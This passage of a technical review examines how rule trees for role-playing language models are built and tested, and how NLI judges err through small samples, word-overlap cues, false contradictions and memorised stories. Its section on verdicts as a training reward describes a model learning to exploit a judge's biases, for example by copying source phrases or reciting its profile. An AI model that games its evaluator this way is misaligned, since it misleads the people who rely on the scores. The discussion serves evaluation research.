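A rule that is right only half the time can pass when it has few non-neutral verdicts. With four such verdicts, at least three must be entailed to reach 0.75. Of the 16 equally likely sequences of four verdicts, four have exactly three entailed and one has all four, so the rule passes with probability 5/16, or 31%.

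The expected number of rules that pass by luck is this probability multiplied by the number of rules tested. The root can have up to 24 rules, and the table assumes that each of the 24 is right half the time.

| Non-neutral verdicts | Entailed verdicts needed | Chance that one rule passes | Expected passes among 24 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 3 | 31% | 7.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 14% | 3.5 |
| 16 | 12 | 3.8% | 0.9 |
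| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.1% | 0.03 |

Small samples can also cause good rules to be rejected. A rule that is right 80% of the time has an 18% chance of scoring below 0.75 on four non-neutral verdicts.

Requiring a minimum number of non-neutral verdicts would remove the worst cases, but Peng and colleagues' paper does not mention such a requirement. Its minimum of 16 scene-action pairs includes neutral ones and applies only to growing a branch. Unless the released code has another limit, a rule can pass either test with one entailed verdict and no contradictions. The paper also doesn't explain what happens when every verdict is neutral and rule accuracy is therefore zero divided by zero.

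The second test gives a failed rule another chance on fewer scenes. Suppose a behaviour has 20 entailed and 20 contradicted verdicts, and its condition is unrelated to whether a verdict is entailed or contradicted. If the condition leaves five of those 40 verdicts, there is a 17% chance that at least four of them are entailed, which is enough for the rule to pass.

The test also favours the rules, because GPT-4.1 proposes them after reading some of the actions that the judge then tests them on. All six of rule A's entailed verdicts could come from the group of scenes that GPT-4.1 read before proposing it. This is a long-standing problem in searching databases for patterns. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, call a pattern a false discovery if it appears in the sample but not in the wider population.

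The published tree sizes suggest that the tests are lenient. The trees average about 145 rules per Fandom character. At three proposals per call, the 58 calls to GPT-4.1 would produce about 175 proposals, so about five in six would have passed. GPT-4.1 may be good at proposing rules, but it seems unlikely that so many of them describe lasting habits. The trees for *Avatar: The Last Airbender* average 497 rules per character, drawn from only about 530 recorded actions.

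Even so, proposing more rules raised the role-playing score on a tenth of the test set. The score rose from 68.53 to 70.33 when the number of proposals per group went from one to four, and from 68.92 to 70.43 when the maximum number of groups went from 4 to 16. The useful rules apparently made up for any false ones, perhaps because a role-playing model can ignore a rule that doesn't fit the scene. False rules matter more if someone reads the tree to learn what the character is like.

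#### Trees built from little data

Very small samples may do more harm. In *Simulating Organized Group Behavior*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of tree to predict the decisions of companies, universities and sports clubs. They built trees for eight organisations with few recorded decisions. Four of these trees gave worse predictions than a model with no rules, three gave better ones and one made no difference. The tree lowered the score for Airbus from 75.0 to 61.4 and raised the score for Princeton from 65.4 to 76.9. Zou and colleagues blame the shortage of data. In all eight cases, adapting a similar organisation's tree gave a better score than using the organisation's own.

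Peng and colleagues found that trees built from only 64 scene-action pairs per fictional character beat human-written profiles on the Fandom benchmark, and that scores kept rising with more pairs.

### What the tests contribute

The most direct evidence for testing rules is the earlier finding that restoring rejected ones lowers the role-playing score. The table compares this effect with those of other changes to the method, using the distilled DeBERTa judge. The averages in the last row are calculated from the scores for each series or band.

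| Version | Fandom | *BanG Dream!* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full method | 61.01 | 79.04 |
| Rejected rules restored | 59.52 | 77.36 |
| Maximum depth 1 (root rules only) | 59.65 | 77.90 |
| Maximum depth 2 | 60.55 | 78.77 |
| Maximum depth 3 | 60.69 | 78.89 |
| No grouping before rules are proposed | 59.44 | 78.27 |
| Simpler measure of similarity in step 1 | 59.73 | 77.82 |
| GPT-4.1 not shown earlier rules and conditions | 60.20 | 78.60 |
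| Only eight proposals tested per node | 60.4 | 77.5 |

Restoring the rejected rules did roughly as much damage as removing all the branches. The drop appeared in all eight Fandom series and in six of the eight bands.

This result supports dropping the least accurate rules, but it doesn't show whether 0.75 is the right standard for keeping one. It also doesn't prove that the rejected rules were false, because restoring them lengthens the role-playing model's input, which might lower its score by itself. Adding the same number of true but irrelevant rules instead would show whether the extra length alone lowers the score.

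The last row comes from the faster version of the method, in which a language model merges the proposals at each node into eight before the judge evaluates them. The average Fandom tree shrank from 80 nodes to about 5, but the score fell by 0.6 points. Most of the branches in the full tree therefore add little on that benchmark, and with a smaller tree, fewer rules are likely to be accepted by chance.

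#### Ranking by accuracy or usability

Peng and colleagues also limited how many rules the role-playing model receives for each scene, and compared three ways of choosing them.

| Rules chosen by | Fandom | *BanG Dream!* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Depth in the tree, deepest first | 58.99 | 77.69 |
| Rule accuracy | 60.53 | 78.71 |
| Rule usability | 60.98 | 79.35 |
| No limit | 61.01 | 79.04 |

Usability did better than accuracy on both benchmarks, and Peng and colleagues conclude that broadly applicable rules give the model better guidance. That makes sense, since a rule like A will rarely help in a new scene even if it is true. But the differences are only 0.45 and 0.64 points. Usability had the higher score in 11 of the 16 series and bands, and if the two rankings were equally good, it would do at least this well by chance about 10% of the time.

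All the rules in this comparison had already passed the accuracy test, so the result suggests using usability to choose among accepted rules. It does not show that usability could replace accuracy in deciding which rules to accept. A rule with 60 entailed and 40 contradicted verdicts has the same usability as rule B but many more exceptions.

### How much the thresholds matter

Peng and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds on a tenth of the test set:

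| Reject threshold | Accept at 0.70 | Accept at 0.75 | Accept at 0.80 | Accept at 0.85 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | 69.28 | 69.74 | 69.35 | 68.82 |
| 0.50 | 69.13 | 70.16 | 70.53 | 69.54 |
| 0.60 | 66.05 | 67.82 | 69.33 | 68.89 |

The scores run from 66.05 to 70.53, but ten of the 12 are within two points of one another. Judging by the scores, the sample seems to cover both benchmarks, which would give it about 1,430 actions. The margin of error for one score would then be 1.3 to 2.4 points either way, depending on how many verdicts were neutral. Comparisons between settings are more precise because they use the same actions, but the 0.37-point difference between the best setting and the chosen one is still too small to matter.

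The two lowest scores come from the settings with the narrowest gap between the thresholds. With thresholds of 0.70 and 0.60, the method refines a rule only if its accuracy falls between them, so it drops many rules whose conditions might have led to useful branches. The grid suggests that the gap should be wide, but it gives little reason to prefer an accept threshold of 0.75 to one of 0.80.

The experiment also used part of the test set that supplied the main results. Choosing the best of 12 settings on that data would slightly inflate the final score. The effect is probably small here, since the scores are so close and Peng and colleagues did not pick the highest.

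Zou and colleagues, who used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.35, found a different order when they tested nine combinations on five organisations with three language models. The average scores ranged from 74.43 to 77.73. The lowest came from a nearby setting, 0.75 and 0.50, which scored second highest in the role-playing grid. Five organisations are too few to show that those thresholds are bad, but an experimenter shouldn't copy either pair without testing it.

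The accepted rules can also differ between settings when the score is flat. *ANIMASK* (2026), another role-playing study, excludes simulated characters who score below a threshold in an interview. Raising the threshold from 70 to 85 points changed the pass rate by 6 to 21 percentage points, but changed adherence, a score for the characters' decisions, by at most 0.017. Comparing the lists of accepted rules as well as the final scores would show whether the setting affects which rules are in the tree.

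### When neutral verdicts should count

Leaving out neutral verdicts can be right for a rule with a condition. Peng and colleagues give the example of a werewolf who turns into a wolf under a full moon. Suppose the story records 200 of his actions, ten of them under a full moon. He transforms in nine of those ten scenes and resists in the other. The remaining 190 actions, such as eating breakfast, are neutral. Rule accuracy is 0.90, which fairly describes the rule's reliability, but usability is only 0.045 because full moons are rare. A high usability requirement would reject the rule, even though it describes one of the most important facts about him.

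However, the order of the tests causes a problem. The first test ignores the condition, so the judge compares "he turns into a wolf" with all 200 actions. Because accuracy is already 0.90, the method keeps the behaviour for every scene and discards the full-moon condition. The role-playing model would then receive the statement even in scenes without a full moon. This could happen to any behaviour that is rare but seldom contradicted, including rule A.

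Zou and colleagues avoid this by asking a different question in the first test. Their judge answers "no" if an action contradicts the statement or is unrelated to it, so the score equals usability. The werewolf rule would score 0.045, fail the first test and go on to the second with its condition attached. Rule B would score 0.60 and miss their threshold of 0.65.

Neutral verdicts are also informative in the second test, because the character had a chance to behave as the rule predicts. Suppose rule A's condition holds in eight scenes, which produce its six entailed and two contradicted verdicts. The behaviour then appears in 75% of the scenes where it should. If the condition holds in 40 scenes and the other 32 verdicts are neutral, the behaviour appears in only 15%. Rule accuracy is 0.75 in both cases, but only the first version is much use for predicting what the character will do.

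The requirement should still be modest, because one action can't display every trait. When Haruhi plans a festival, she may hand out tasks, argue with Kyon or run off to find costumes. If she hands out tasks in a third of such scenes, that may be a real habit even though most verdicts are neutral.

### A safer acceptance rule

A safer method would require enough evidence as well as a high enough ratio. The numbers below are reasonable starting points but have not been tested.

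1. Set aside some episodes before proposing any rules. Use the rest to propose and screen them, and test the survivors once on the episodes set aside.
2. Require at least 20 non-neutral verdicts from at least five episodes.
3. Require a rule accuracy of at least 0.75, and a lower Wilson limit above 0.50.
4. Keep a behaviour for all scenes only if its usability is at least 0.50. Otherwise, keep its condition and require a usability of at least 0.20 in the scenes where the condition holds.
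5. Refine rules that have enough evidence but middling accuracy, and label those with too little evidence "undecided".

The minimum count is needed because the lower limit alone can accept a rule on very few verdicts. Four entailed verdicts out of four give a lower limit of 0.51, which satisfies step 3, but a rule that is right half the time has a one in 16 chance of producing them. With 20 non-neutral verdicts, 15 entailed ones give a lower limit of 0.53. Requiring a lower limit of 0.75 would be much stricter, since a rule with 40 non-neutral verdicts would need 36 entailed ones.

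Under this method, rule A becomes undecided and rule B still goes on to refinement. If no condition separates rule B's exceptions from its other cases, it would be better to keep the rule with a note of its accuracy than to discard it. Zou and colleagues have a similar category for statements with little evidence when they update an existing tree. They keep a statement if fewer than three events support or contradict it, because that is too few to justify deletion. Three is a low minimum, though, and keeping an old rule for lack of evidence is different from accepting a new one.

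#### Testing on separate episodes

Testing a rule on separate episodes guards against accepting one that fits only the actions that suggested it. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of conversations in a cooperation game, developed its rules for classifying messages on half of 200 labelled episodes and used the other half once, to measure agreement. Peng and colleagues similarly test a whole tree of rules on the second half of the story, but one cannot tell from the final score which rules still hold.

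Screening and testing rules on separate data also makes the correction for testing many rules less strict. The Bonferroni correction divides a 5% limit on false acceptances among 24 rules, so each rule needs a result that would have a probability below 0.21% if the rule were right only half the time. That takes 17 entailed verdicts out of 20, and eight out of eight would not be enough. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) describes a version that counts only the rules that pass the first screening as tests on the second set. If eight of the 24 pass, the limit for each is 0.63%, and 16 out of 20 is enough.

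Splitting the data leaves fewer cases in each part, so some true rules become undetectable, according to the same paper. If a third of an average Fandom character's 230 or so actions are set aside, rule B would have about 65 non-neutral verdicts in that third, but rule A would have only six. When there isn't enough data to split, an alternative is to count a rule's verdicts without the group of scenes that suggested it. This removes the advantage a rule gets from being tested on those scenes, but when many rules are tested, some may still pass by luck.

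The episodes set aside for testing can be chosen at random or taken from the end of the period. Random episodes test whether a rule holds generally, and later ones also test whether it lasts. Zou and colleagues found significant changes in behaviour over time in more than 57% of the organisations whose histories came from Wikipedia. Updating the trees with newer decisions raised the average score from 68.6 to 72.1. If a character is supposed to change, a rule that fails on later episodes may have been true earlier, and the tree should record when it applied.

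## Where NLI judges go wrong

A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time still gets one verdict in ten wrong. Random mistakes mostly make differences between systems harder to detect, but mistakes that follow a pattern can favour one system over another. Checking a random sample of ordinary cases may not reveal the pattern.

### Judging from the hypothesis alone

Workers wrote the hypotheses in the Stanford corpus on request, and people asked to write a false sentence tend to use the same words. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that most strongly indicate a contradiction. In 2018, research groups led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak showed that a classifier could use such cues to beat chance by a wide margin without seeing the premise.

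Larger models learn the same cues. In *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), a T5 model trained only on hypotheses correctly labelled 70.9% of pairs in the Stanford corpus and 64.2% in MultiNLI, compared with about a third for guessing. It still reached 52.6% on ANLI, a later dataset whose writers were trying to fool a model.

These figures show that the cues exist, not that a particular judge relies on them. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested reliance by giving a trained RoBERTa classifier premises with no useful information. Its accuracy was 23.3 percentage points higher on hypotheses with known cues than on those without, where it did worse than guessing.

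Prompted models seem less prone to this. When *SEA-NLI* (2026) withheld the premise from Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, the model's F1 on one set of English pairs fell from 86.8 to 20.9. The study concludes that its dataset has no simple cues, but a prompted model has never learned the dataset's patterns and may answer "neutral" when it has no premise. If the F1 is an average over three equally common labels, answering "neutral" every time would score about 17. The drop is therefore better evidence that the model relies on the premise than that the dataset has no simple cues.

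Indirect evidence also suggests that large models use cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) corrupted the texts in several benchmarks and found that every system kept much more of its performance on MultiNLI than on ANLI. Cues that survive the corruption are a more likely explanation than memorisation of MultiNLI, even though it is the older benchmark. The training data of OLMo, an open model, contained about 72% of the premises in the first two parts of ANLI and only 21% of those in MultiNLI, so familiarity with the source texts should have helped more on ANLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024) had also found almost no benefit from contamination in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

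The problem remains when a judge is trained on text written by a language model. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on hypotheses from the Stanford corpus labelled 72% of that corpus correctly without the premises, and 88% of a set written by GPT-4. The same problem could affect the Active-Passive-Constraint score, because Peng and Shang trained its DeBERTa judges on profiles, questions and replies written by GPT-4.

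In role-playing results, this fault would make verdicts depend on the wording of the prediction. For example, a judge might label "Haruhi never waits for an answer" as contradicted by almost any reference action. An experimenter can test for this by replacing each premise with an empty one, such as "Something happened." Nearly all the verdicts should then be neutral.

### Judging from shared words

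A classifier may label a hypothesis as entailed because it reuses the premise's words, even if it changes who did what. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gives the premise "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and the hypothesis "The scientist advised the judge". All the main words in the hypothesis appear in the premise, but the premise doesn't entail it.

In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS from such traps. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) describes the three shortcuts it targets:

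- **Lexical overlap:** the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, as in the example above.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The teacher near the boys laughed" contains "the boys laughed".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the boys slept, the teacher left" contains "the boys slept".

HANS has only two labels, so neutral and contradicted verdicts both count as "not entailed".

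*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base, an ordinary classifier, scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but only 52.4% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. On the lexical-overlap pairs that are not entailed, it scored 9.5%, wrongly labelling about nine in ten as entailed. The study then searched for shortcuts automatically and retrained the classifier to depend on them less. This raised accuracy on those pairs to 54.3% and lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 0.9 points, but the results varied widely between training runs (±18.9 points).

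Newer language models are also sensitive to word overlap. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models usually did better on the original NLI pairs in its metaphor datasets than on paraphrased versions with fewer shared words. Scores also tended to be lower for longer sentences, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

When a story has several characters, the obvious danger is that the judge will accept a prediction that reverses their roles. If the reference action is that Haruhi orders Kyon to film Nagato, a prediction that Kyon orders Haruhi to film Nagato is wrong but uses the same words. Swapping the names in about 100 correct predictions and judging them again would show how often the judge detects the reversal. This test needs to exclude predictions with verbs such as "meets", because swapping the names doesn't change their meaning.

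### Texts about different people or events

Most NLI training data is labelled on the assumption that both texts describe the same situation. In one pair from the Stanford corpus, the premise is that a black race car starts up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, which makes sense only if both sentences are about the same event. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to label descriptions of different events as contradictions.

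*On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* tested what happens when that assumption fails. The researchers took claims from two fact-checking datasets and searched Wikipedia for possibly relevant passages. They paired each claim with sentences from those passages and ran a RoBERTa classifier on the pairs. They then sampled pairs that the classifier had marked as entailed or contradicted and whose sentence came from outside the correct Wikipedia page. They labelled these 1,143 pairs by hand and used them to test other judges.

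RoBERTa wrongly labelled a retrieved sentence as contradicting the claim that Wales has a large region rich in coal. The sentence describes prospective deposits of rare-earth elements. Coal is not a rare-earth element, so the sentence has no bearing on the claim, wherever the deposits are.

The table shows how a T5 model did after training on different datasets, compared with a prompted Gemini model that saw eight examples.

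| Judge | "Contradicted" verdicts that were right | "Entailed" verdicts that were right | Neutral pairs labelled neutral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| T5, Stanford corpus | 8.4% | 50.8% | 22.0% |
| T5, MultiNLI | 10.9% | 62.8% | 42.2% |
| T5, ANLI | 19.0% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| T5, five datasets together | 15.8% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 36.8% | 56.6% | 90.5% |

Gemini was much better at recognising irrelevant evidence, but it found only 59% of the real contradictions, while the T5 model trained on all five datasets found 92%. The Gemini model is also old, released in early 2024. The benchmark is deliberately hard, since one classifier had already labelled every pair in it as entailed or contradicted. Error rates on randomly paired texts should be lower.

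As a remedy, the researchers tried removing entailed and contradicted training pairs that shared few words, because they thought annotators had reached those labels only by assuming that both texts described the same event. The T5 model then labelled 69.1% of neutral pairs correctly, up from 53.9%, and 20.3% of its "contradicted" verdicts were right, up from 15.8%. The filter may also make a classifier worse at recognising paraphrases, which the study did not test. If nearly all the remaining training pairs with few shared words are neutral, the classifier could learn to label any such pair neutral.

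The same fault affects working systems. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for planted misinformation in the documents a chatbot retrieves. Its NLI classifier, BART trained on MultiNLI, gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to merely unrelated text. Giri and colleagues therefore stopped using contradiction and scored answers only by entailment, with a default score of 0.5 if no document showed meaningful entailment. With claims of 8 to 12 words, about 70% of the scores fell back to that default, so they added context to each claim.

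False contradictions would do the most harm when testing rules, because most recorded actions have nothing to do with a given rule. If the judge mistook a tenth of the neutral actions for contradictions, the accuracy of the earlier rule A would fall from 0.75 to 0.35, and the method would reject it. The accuracy of rule B, which has few neutral verdicts, would barely change. This error therefore removes mainly rules about rare behaviour.

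Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by telling their judge to answer "unknown" when an action is irrelevant, and their small DeBERTa judge learned from those answers. An off-the-shelf NLI classifier would lack this protection. A quick test is to pair each rule with actions from an unrelated story and check that almost every verdict is neutral, as it should be.

### Paraphrase and distant evidence

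An NLI judge is more likely to reject a supported claim if the claim uses different words from its source or combines facts from distant parts of it. Both are normal in a good summary.

Godbole and Jia studied this with five judges: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three open models from the MiniCheck series, including Bespoke-7B. They split one of the 11 datasets into its four parts, which gave them 14. They measured copying as the share of each claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document, then sorted the claims into five groups from least to most copied.

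All five judges tended to reject supported claims that shared few word sequences with the document, and to accept unsupported claims that shared many. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims among those that copied most from the document. Godbole and Jia conclude that the judges may respond largely to word overlap. Subtle errors could also explain some of this pattern, because an unsupported claim that copies most of its source often differs from it by one small detail, which anyone might miss. Rewording the same claims and judging them again would separate the two explanations.

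In a test of distant evidence, Bespoke-7B judged the same claims twice, once against whole documents and once against chunks of 500 tokens. The chunked version accepted a claim if any one chunk supported it, and it accepted about 6% fewer claims. The difference was largest for claims whose matching words were spread over several chunks. On eight of 11 datasets, the verdict on more than 10% of these claims changed from supported to unsupported, while changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. Since the judge and the claims were the same in both runs, this is good evidence that chunking causes the extra rejections. *SummaC* has the same weakness to a greater degree because its chunks are single sentences.

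#### Judges that disagree with each other

Two judges can have similar accuracy but make different mistakes. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap between the claims each judge flagged as unsupported, dividing the number flagged by both by the number flagged by at least one. If each judge flags 100 claims and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The measured overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. Someone who reads the flagged claims to learn what is wrong with a summariser could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the judge.

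The judges were also wrong about whole systems. Although all five had a balanced accuracy of 68–72% on one set of interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, and the MiniCheck version of RoBERTa overestimated it by 11.2. When a single unsupported claim made the whole summary count as unsupported, these errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points. On one set of news texts, GPT-4-turbo was off by 7.3 points for small language models but only 0.8 for large ones, which would distort a comparison between them.

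The judges were more reliable at ranking systems. A judge got a comparison between systems wrong if it found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that they showed. On eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the comparisons wrong and Bespoke-7B got 20% wrong. No judge reversed a significant difference. However, each dataset covered at most six systems, most of them too similar to tell apart, so this was not a severe test.

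Stronger judges than these five are now available. The study also treats the human labels as correct, although Godbole and Jia acknowledge that some may be wrong or ambiguous.

The wording around a claim can also affect the verdict. Giri and colleagues found that opening an answer with "Based on the provided context" lowered the probability of entailment even when the answer was correct. This gives some support to the idea that cautious phrasing contributed to the neutral verdicts on health answers from Bangladesh, although a stock opening is different from a hedged claim. In role-playing, a model that writes in the plain style of a Fandom synopsis could outscore one that describes the same actions more vividly.

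### Judging whether a claim is true instead of whether it follows

A language model's knowledge of the world can interfere with its judgement of whether one text supports another. The model is more likely to answer "entailed" if it would judge the hypothesis true even without the premise, a problem that *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls attestation bias.

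To show this, the study took labelled pairs and replaced each premise with a random one. The new premises did not support the hypotheses, so "entailed" was always wrong. The models still gave that answer, and more often when they treated the hypothesis as true.

Research on logic puzzles separates belief from validity more cleanly. A competition described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) used 960 syllogisms in four balanced groups: valid with a believable conclusion, valid with an unbelievable one, and the same two for invalid arguments. Each system's score was

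$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

where CE, the content effect, measures how much believability influences the answers. With an accuracy of 90, a system with no content effect scores 90, but one with a content effect of 5 scores only 32.

Telling a model to ignore plausibility does not reliably stop it from judging an inference by whether the conclusion is believable. The prompt in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly gave this instruction and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the models often kept the same bias. One model accepted the conclusion that no birds are cows, which is true but did not follow from the premises, one of which was that some mammals are not birds. The model's written reasoning justified an answer that probably came from its knowledge of birds.

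*DERELAB* (2026) found a related bias, in which models tended to stick to an earlier conclusion when new information undermined it. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Sometimes a model correctly identified how the new information affected the conclusion but gave an entailment verdict that contradicted this in the same reply.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) provides the closest evidence on judges that compare an answer with a reference. It deliberately used reference answers that conflicted with knowledge from the judges' training, and the judges often failed to follow the reference. The paper covers only question answering and cautions that the same failures may not arise with summaries or dialogue.

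#### Famous stories

The characters in the role-playing benchmarks are well known, so a judge may have memorised what they did. In a footnote, Peng and Shang report that GPT-4 models had memorised scenes from famous works such as *A Game of Thrones*, which biased the evaluation. This helps to explain why they used Llama 3.1 8B to play the characters, but their judge was GPT-4.1, which belongs to the GPT-4 series.

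Memorising the story is less of a problem for a judge than for a role-playing model, because the judge receives the reference action anyway. It could still matter when a prediction adds a detail that the reference leaves out. If the detail is true to the story, a judge that has memorised the scene may label the prediction entailed, when it would be neutral based on the reference alone. This error would favour role-playing models that have also memorised the story. Neither role-playing study measured this effect.

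Peng and Shang's 2024 study kept the judge from relying on its memory of a story by using three invented characters. With existing characters, an experimenter can change all the names and see whether the verdicts change. Changing the events is a stronger test. In *A Game of Thrones*, Joffrey has Ned Stark executed, so the experimenter could write a reference action in which Joffrey exiles him instead. The judge should then find that the reference entails a prediction of exile and contradicts a prediction of execution. If the judge does worse on altered references than on real ones, it is relying on memory.

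### Plausible additions

An NLI judge should label a fluent, on-topic sentence neutral if it has no basis in the source. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) found that an NLI score did not identify texts containing such sentences. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. A small DeBERTa classifier compared every sentence with the trial record, and each summary's score was the average probability of entailment across its sentences.

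One person rated 51 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average rating of 1.55. The NLI score correlated at 0.304 with the overall human rating (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53), but at −0.058 with the rating for unsupported claims. Calculated the same way, the interval for the second correlation is about −0.33 to 0.22, which is consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one.

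In NLI, a sentence that is consistent with the premise but does not follow from it is neutral, so its probability of entailment should be low. Williams writes that NLI checks whether a sentence is consistent with the source, and that a plausible invention that contradicts nothing therefore gets a normal entailment score. A judge that gives such a sentence a normal score is doing the task poorly.

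Another possible explanation is that the classifier gave low scores to most sentences, including supported ones, and so could not score the invented ones much lower. The average probability of entailment was only 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini. The premise was a whole trial record, and long premises are hard for NLI classifiers. Comparing the sentences with shorter passages, or using a stronger judge, would test this explanation.

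Oddly, the study also found that the average probability of *contradiction* correlated positively with the human rating for balanced reporting, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.66. Since 3 is the best rating, this would mean that summaries with more apparent contradictions were more balanced. Williams treats the correlation as a sign that the classifier detects one-sided reporting, which would be right only if one of the scales had been reversed.

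Adding relevant research abstracts to the prompts raised the average entailment score by 0.0125. The increase is tiny, though statistically clear with 1,800 pairs of summaries. If the score doesn't track unsupported claims, the increase can't show that the models made fewer of them.

An experimenter can test a judge for this weakness by adding one invented but plausible sentence to each of 100 faithful texts. A sentence-by-sentence judge should label nearly all of the new sentences neutral. An experimenter can also give a prompted judge more specific instructions. Under the prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers with quotations, the judge must not use outside knowledge and must check whether a claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds one that isn't there. In the film scene, "Haruhi recruits the whole school as minions" overstates the reference action,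 while "Haruhi also books a studio" adds to it.

### Verdicts as a training reward

A judge does more harm when a system learns from its verdicts, because the system can learn the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad replies. If a model writes 20 bad replies and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%, assuming the mistakes are independent. Training on the selected replies then makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

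Peng and Shang's 2024 study used the Active-Passive-Constraint score to train a role-playing model. They sampled several replies to a question, used the score to decide which were better, and trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely and the others less likely. To avoid rewarding the model for replies that merely suited its eventual evaluator, they used a separate scoring system for each character during training.

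The table shows the average human rating, out of 10, before and after this training.

| Method | Alice | Bob | Eve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model already trained on invented conversations | 6.4 → 6.8 | 6.2 → 6.8 | 4.6 → 5.2 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 6.8 → 7.6 | 7.2 → 7.8 | 5.0 → 6.6 |
| Only relevant statements in the prompt | 6.8 → 7.6 | 6.8 → 8.2 | 5.8 → 7.0 |

People, GPT-4 and the DeBERTa judge all rated each of the nine combinations higher after training, which is good evidence that the replies really improved. But the test covered only ten questions per character and one round of training, so it doesn't show what would happen if training continued for much longer. For six famous figures with longer profiles, the study reports only the automatic score. The average rose from 5.7 to 6.9 with relevant statements in the prompt, but the scores for Spartacus and Cleopatra fell slightly.

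*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) trained a summariser by rewarding summaries that an NLI model classified as entailed by the article. Both automatic and human evaluation favoured the trained system. But the human judgments and the NLI score diverged, and the paper acknowledges that the summaries pick up the NLI model's biases. This training also can't correct errors that the NLI model doesn't detect.

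Godbole and Jia cite work by Ramprasad and Wallace, who raised the scores of automatic judges by editing claims without changing their meaning. A system under training could find such edits by trial and error and learn to exploit the judge. Given the biases described above, a summariser might learn to copy whole phrases from the source. A role-playing model might recite its profile, so that Alice mentions her guitar and her shyness whenever a question allows it, which would make the conversation tedious even though every statement was faithful.

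The best safeguard is to keep one judge and some human ratings out of training, and check them periodically. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the others level off or fall, the model is probably learning to suit that judge. Changes in reply length and in the share of phrases copied from the source can give an earlier warning.

### One model in several roles

Models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong on the same case 1% of the time, but if their mistakes are identical, the second judge adds no information and this rises to 10%.

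The role-playing studies use OpenAI's models for several tasks. In the 2025 study, GPT-4.1 turned the written profiles into programs and judged the resulting actions. In the 2026 study, GPT-4.1 proposed the rules and GPT-4.1-mini tested them. Its main score follows the 2025 method, and GPT-4.1 was also the automatic judge in the comparison of new opening scenes. If GPT-4.1 misinterprets a character, it could propose a false rule, GPT-4.1-mini could accept it, and the final judge could favour actions that follow it.

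Two features of the design limit this risk. Llama wrote the actions, so GPT-4.1 was not judging its own text. The final judge also had a reference action from the story, which no OpenAI model had written. *Play Favorites* (2025) presents a statistical method for measuring self-bias, the tendency of a language model to favour its own output.

The results give some reassurance too. In the new opening scenes, GPT-4.1 preferred the rule trees in 38.0% of cases and the human-written profiles in 26.0%, both within two points of the human figures. Peng and colleagues also rebuilt the trees with Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model, in place of GPT-4.1. Averaged over the eight Fandom series, the scores were:

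| Source of the character information | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Human-written profile | 58.33 |
| Tree built with Qwen3-Coder | 59.79 |
| Tree built with GPT-4.1-mini | 60.38 |
| Tree built with GPT-4.1 | 61.01 |

More than half of the advantage over human-written profiles remains when Qwen3-Coder writes the rules, so the judge and GPT-4.1 sharing a model family can't explain all of it. The other 1.2 points could arise because GPT-4.1 writes better rules or because the judge is biased towards them. Scoring both sets of actions with a judge from a third company would help settle this.

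The same problem can arise when a language model helps to build the test. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* used a program to create contradictions by changing a name, number or word in an entailed sentence, and kept only those that a language model also labelled as contradictions. Cases that such a model gets wrong are therefore less likely to appear in the test, which may inflate the scores of similar judges. Even so, on 315 pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched 79.9% of the labels and GPT-5.4 mini matched 73.7%, while two people matched 82.9% and 89.1%.

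### Five probes

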